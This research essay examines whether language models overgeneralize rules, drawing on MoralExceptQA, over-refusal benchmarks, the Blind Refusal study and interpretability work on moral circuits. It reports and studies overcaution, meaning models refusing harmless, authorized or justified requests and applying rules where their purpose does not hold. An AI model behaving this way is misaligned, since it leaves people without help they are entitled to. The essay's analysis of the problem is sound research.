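*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 stories about whether someone may break a rule. In some of the stories, a summer camp bans cannonballing into the pool because the splashes ruin the pictures in a nearby art tent. In one of these, there is no art class that day, so a splash can't ruin anything. The other stories involve cutting in line or interfering with a neighbour's property. The stories vary in whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would gain and who would lose. The table shows some answers from people in the United States.

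| Story | Said it was OK |
|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar orders without waiting in line | 88% |
| A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skips the line | 5% |
| Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter because a stranger will otherwise kill his son | 87% |
| Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows because a stranger offers him $100 | 3% |
| A bee is attacking a child, who cannonballs into the pool to escape | 70% |
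| A child too small to make much noise cannonballs, but still makes a big splash that could ruin the art | 32% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes human morality as guided by rules but not bound by them, and these answers fit that description. The quiet child's splash could still ruin the pictures, and most people said she shouldn't jump.

The language models of 2022 did badly. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with the majority on 64% of the stories, compared with the 61% it would have scored by always saying no. The published figures imply that it rejected about 52 of the 58 breaches that most people accepted and accepted about one of the 90 that most people rejected. When the researchers asked for explanations, InstructGPT cited the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances in 79% of cases. It rejected cannonballing even when there was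 no art class.

InstructGPT resembled Wertheimer's pupils, who knew the formula for the area of a parallelogram but not why it worked. It did about as well as random guessing when asked whether an act fitted the purpose of the rule. But one of the other models accepted every breach, and another accepted nearly all. These older models may simply have been biased towards one answer, which was "no" for InstructGPT.

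Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer questions about the rule's purpose and what everyone stood to gain or lose before it gave a verdict. It now wrongly rejected only about 34 of the 58 acceptable breaches, but it wrongly accepted about 17 of the other 90. Its agreement with people rose only to 66%, and was still not much better than chance on the stories about the pool.

Newer models are more flexible. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that most models became more willing to break a rule when the story gave a reason to, and that this effect was much larger for keeping promises than for not cheating. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), models nearly always chose to break the rule in three of six dilemmas, including one about a runaway trolley and one about stolen food. But a model that breaks one rule to save a life may just be following another rule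 against harm. The day without an art class is a better test of overgeneralization, because the only reason to allow the jump is that the ban has no purpose that day.

### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A harmless request can contain the same words as a harmful one. A model that refuses it has extended a rule meant to prevent harm to a harmless case, which researchers call over-refusal.

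Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, which checks whether models refuse 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Justin Cui and colleagues later built OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't. Across 32 models, they found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.89). Developers seemed to be making models safer partly by making them more likely to refuse anything that looked like a harmful request.

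Current models have largely stopped making the simplest mistakes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated, so they barely distinguish one model from another. Developers may have trained their models on similar questions, though, and the problem can persist in specialized work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues used 2,390 real examples from a student network-defense competition and found that models tended to refuse authorized defensive tasks when the wording resembled an attack.

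*Refuse without Refusal*, a study of over-refusal, comes close to testing Baron's idea that people overextend rules because they learned them without the reasons. It divides the answers that developers use in safety training into a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. The apology caused false refusals. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. This result is consistent with the idea that learning the reason for a rule helps a model recognize where the rule stops applying. But the apology is the same for every request, so a model can easily learn to produce it whenever a request contains an alarming word. Removing the apology might have helped even if the explanations taught the model nothing.

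A refusal is also different from a moral judgment. GPT-5 often helped with taboo acts that it condemned, and a model can refuse a question without implying that the person asking did anything wrong.

Developers have said publicly that they don't want models to refuse needlessly or moralize. In May 2024, OpenAI published its Model Spec, under which its models were to keep refusals short and never be preachy. In one of its examples, the model should help a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance as a fault to avoid.

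Anthropic also discusses there how a narrow rule can generalize badly, using the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions. If training enforced this even when it wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. This is a developer's worry, not an experimental result, but it suggests that training a model to follow a rule where its reason doesn't apply can change the model's broader character.

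These documents also affect how we should interpret models' verdicts. A model that lectures a man for eating with his hands is acting against its developer's stated wishes, although it may have learned the lecture from human writing. A lenient model may only have learned not to preach.

### Refusing to help people evade bad rules

The classic tests measure whether a model refuses requests that break no rule and do no harm. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied requests to break rules that don't deserve obedience. A model wrote 1,290 requests for help with evading a rule. In 209, the rule was sound, like a speed limit near a school. In the others, the rule was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by an authority with no right to do so, or it was a good rule but the user had a strong claim to be an exception. Automated checks removed cases in which a politically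 moderate reader wouldn't immediately see the problem.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations (different models, or the same model with different settings). The models declined 75.4% of requests to evade defective rules and 95.8% of requests to evade sound ones. Declining includes sympathetic answers that suggest a legal alternative but leave the user unable to do what they asked about. More than half of the requests needed knowledge that could be dangerous elsewhere, such as how to defeat a lock. Without those requests, the models still declined 59.6% of requests to evade defective rules.

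The table shows how often models helped.

| Model | Sound rules | Defective rules | Sound rules, no dangerous knowledge | Defective rules, no dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 39% | 4% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 33% | 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0% | 10% | 0% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 58% | 61% | 83% |
| All 18 configurations | 4% | 25% | 7% | 40% |

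Grok 4 helped the most but was poor at telling sound rules from bad ones. When a request needed no dangerous knowledge, it helped people evade 61% of the sound rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished the two kinds of rule much better. Its rates of helping with each kind differed by 60 percentage points, compared with 22 for Grok.

The cases most like harmless violations involve arbitrary or obsolete rules. Examples include an employer who forbids the colour red for no reason, and a city that makes residents sort their recycling into five categories and then sends it all to the same landfill. Pattison and colleagues report results for these only as part of a larger group that also includes unjust and unfair rules, and models helped with about 24% of that group. They count victimless breaches, such as crossing an empty street at two in the morning, as justified exceptions, and models helped with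 23% of those exceptions. Both figures are close to the overall rate, so they give no sign that models help more readily with breaking pointless rules than unjust ones. But the groups are so mixed that models might have helped the employee who wants to wear red much more often than these averages suggest.

The model discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of the cases with a defective rule, and in more than half of its refusals. Those refusals are a little like moral dumbfounding, because the model keeps its answer after acknowledging a good argument against it. However, unlike a dumbfounded person, the model often gave another reason. I calculate from the results for each model that only about 14% of the answers on defective rules were refusals that neither discussed the defect nor mentioned a separate harm.

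The true share may be higher, because the grading model flagged such discussions and harms more readily than the human reviewers did.

The requests also gave models other reasons to refuse. In one, a volunteer who leaves water in the desert for refugees asks how to disconnect the GPS antenna on a truck without setting off an alert. Even if the law against leaving the water is cruel, a model could refuse because it would be explaining how to defeat a tracking device. The researchers excluded forgery for this reason, but kept trespass and tampering because models would help with milder requests. The 75.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often models defend silly rules in everyday use.

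We also don't know how often people would decline. Two reviewers checked samples of the requests and the grading, but nobody gave people the same requests for comparison. A hospital's database administrator might well refuse to create hidden patient records for a doctor who says that the official ones endanger immigrants, and a model, like the administrator, can't easily check the story. A policy of refusing such requests could be over-inclusive in Schauer's sense and still be worth having. The researchers argue instead, in their newsletter, Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, that developers should train models to judge which rules deserve to be followed.

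### The same machinery for morals and manners

Examining a model's internal workings may show whether it judges bad manners the same way as cruelty. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The models had from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

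The researchers looked at attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the place where the model is predicting the next one. To find out which heads affect a verdict, they used a method called activation patching:

1. Give the model the unfinished sentence "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" and record how much it favours words like "acceptable" over words like "wrong".
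2. Change "Mocking" to "Comforting" and save the output of one attention head.
3. Run the sentence about mocking again, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the answer moves towards "acceptable".

If the answer changes a lot, the head helps produce the verdict. The researchers repeated this for every head and picked the ten in each model that seemed to matter most for moral verdicts. They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs of phrases, which five people had checked. Some pairs were about manners (greeting or avoiding the host at a party) and others about prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), taste or evidence.

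The ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral verdicts as on the other verdicts about conduct (a ratio of 1.00), so they were not specific to morality. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 0.90. Disabling the heads weakened the models' preference for the better version by about 23% for moral pairs and 28% for the others.

The models could still tell the standards apart. When the researchers asked them to complete a phrase with what it was "a matter of", the models favoured the human annotators' choice of standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But this knowledge only slightly affected their verdicts. Interfering with the internal signal for morality weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

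We would expect the shared heads if a model has a general capacity for telling good from bad, but they don't show that its verdicts on etiquette derive from harm. A model could learn about cruelty and table manners from separate pieces of human writing and still use the same heads to express its verdicts on both.

The heads aren't specific to norms either. When the question left out the word "morally", they played just as large a part in judging whether winning a raffle is good or bad, which doesn't involve judging anyone's conduct. Part of their role may also be to choose evaluative words. When the models had to choose between options labelled A and B, only about half of them were affected more by disabling these heads than by disabling any of the random sets.

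In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) emphasize differences between kinds of norm. They examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, they averaged a model's internal state over stories about violations of it and subtracted the average over contrasting stories, such as ones about breaches of social norms. The difference is a direction that researchers can add to the model's internal state to strengthen the model's concern for that foundation, or subtract to weaken it.

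In all seven models trained only to predict text, each of the five directions helped distinguish Reddit posts about its moral foundation from posts about social norms, although the weakest was only slightly better than chance. Adding or subtracting a direction also changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 cases. Later training made the distinctions clearer in some models and less clear in others.

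Yu and colleagues conclude that their results favour theories with several moral concerns over Schein and Gray's theory that all morality is about harm. The results show that a model can learn from text alone to distinguish these concerns, but they are weaker evidence against Schein and Gray's theory. A person who condemns both incest and theft because they seem harmful can still tell them apart. A model might separate purity from fairness just because stories about purity mention bodies and stories about fairness mention cheating.

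The two studies are compatible, since a model can recognize different kinds of norm and still use the same internal mechanism to judge them. Researchers could test whether a model's verdicts on harmless violations depend on perceived harm by weakening the direction for care, the foundation that covers harm, and then asking the model about Julie and Mark or a man who eats with his hands. If they do, the verdicts should become more lenient. The researchers would also need to check that the model hadn't become more lenient about everything, including ugly murals.

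### What a model can tell us about people

A model that condemns a harmless act shows that a system can learn to do so without a body that feels sick or neighbours to please, but it doesn't show that people learn it that way. Liga and colleagues don't take a side on whether morality is a separate domain, as Turiel holds, or one use of a general capacity to evaluate.

Models are more useful for testing whether a proposed explanation could work. Baron and Cushman both describe processes that should extend a rule to harmless cases. Researchers can't control everything a child hears about right and wrong, but they can choose which verdicts to add to a model's training, repeat the training with one change, and test thousands of cases without the boredom or desire to please an interviewer that can affect people's answers in a long session.

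### Training on harm alone

The most direct test would be to train a model only on harm-based norms and then ask it about harmless violations. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The researchers could start with a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training on refusals or moral judgments. They would invent acts so that human writing contained no verdicts on them. One copy of the model would learn from stories in which these acts hurt somebody and the correct answer is "wrong", mixed with stories about ordinary permitted acts. A second copy would learn from the same number of stories about something unrelated to morality, such as whether a tool suits a job. Both copies would then judge new cases and estimate how likely each act was to hurt someone.

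| New case | What it would suggest if only the first copy became harsher |
|---|---|
| One of the invented acts, in a story that rules out harm | The model has extended the harm-based rule |
| A disgusting act that resembles none of the invented ones | Training on harm has spread to purity |
| A breach of etiquette | Training on harm has spread to conventional norms |
| An odd act that breaks no norm | The model has become harsher about anything unusual |

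If the first copy became harsher only in the first case, a harm-based rule could explain why a model condemns a harmless version of a harmful act, but not why it condemns bad table manners. If the copy became harsher in all four cases, it would have learned to condemn more in general, which is a less interesting result. If it also came to expect harm in the stories that rule harm out, perceived harm would explain the result better than overgeneralization would.

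A third copy could learn the same verdicts with a short reason attached, such as "the act made some children ill". If Baron is right about why people overextend rules, this copy should condemn fewer harmless cases than the first. The researchers could also include some harmless cases labelled as permitted and count how many it takes for the model to learn the exception.

The closest published study is *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a version of Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, that they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They then trained copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests all involved harassment for some copies and illegal acts for others. Both kinds of training made the models safer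 across a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds that the researchers had removed from the training examples.

This is good evidence that the effects of training on one kind of harm spread to others. But HarmBench, the safety test they used, consists of harmful requests, so it measured only spread that a developer would want. It can't show whether the models also became harsher about eating a dead dog or wearing a cap at a funeral. The researchers could find out by asking the same models to judge harmless violations and comparing their verdicts with the original model's.

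Del Pinal and colleagues' explanation of the spread would also complicate the proposed experiment. They think a model learns to imitate many characters as it learns to predict text, and later training makes it favor one of them. A model that condemns bad manners after training on injuries might therefore be imitating a strict character from its training text, who objects to both, instead of extending a rule about harm. Using invented acts doesn't rule this out, because such a character would have opinions about new acts too. Researchers could train a small model from scratch on text that never condemns a harmless act, but they would first have to find and remove every such judgment, including those in children's stories.
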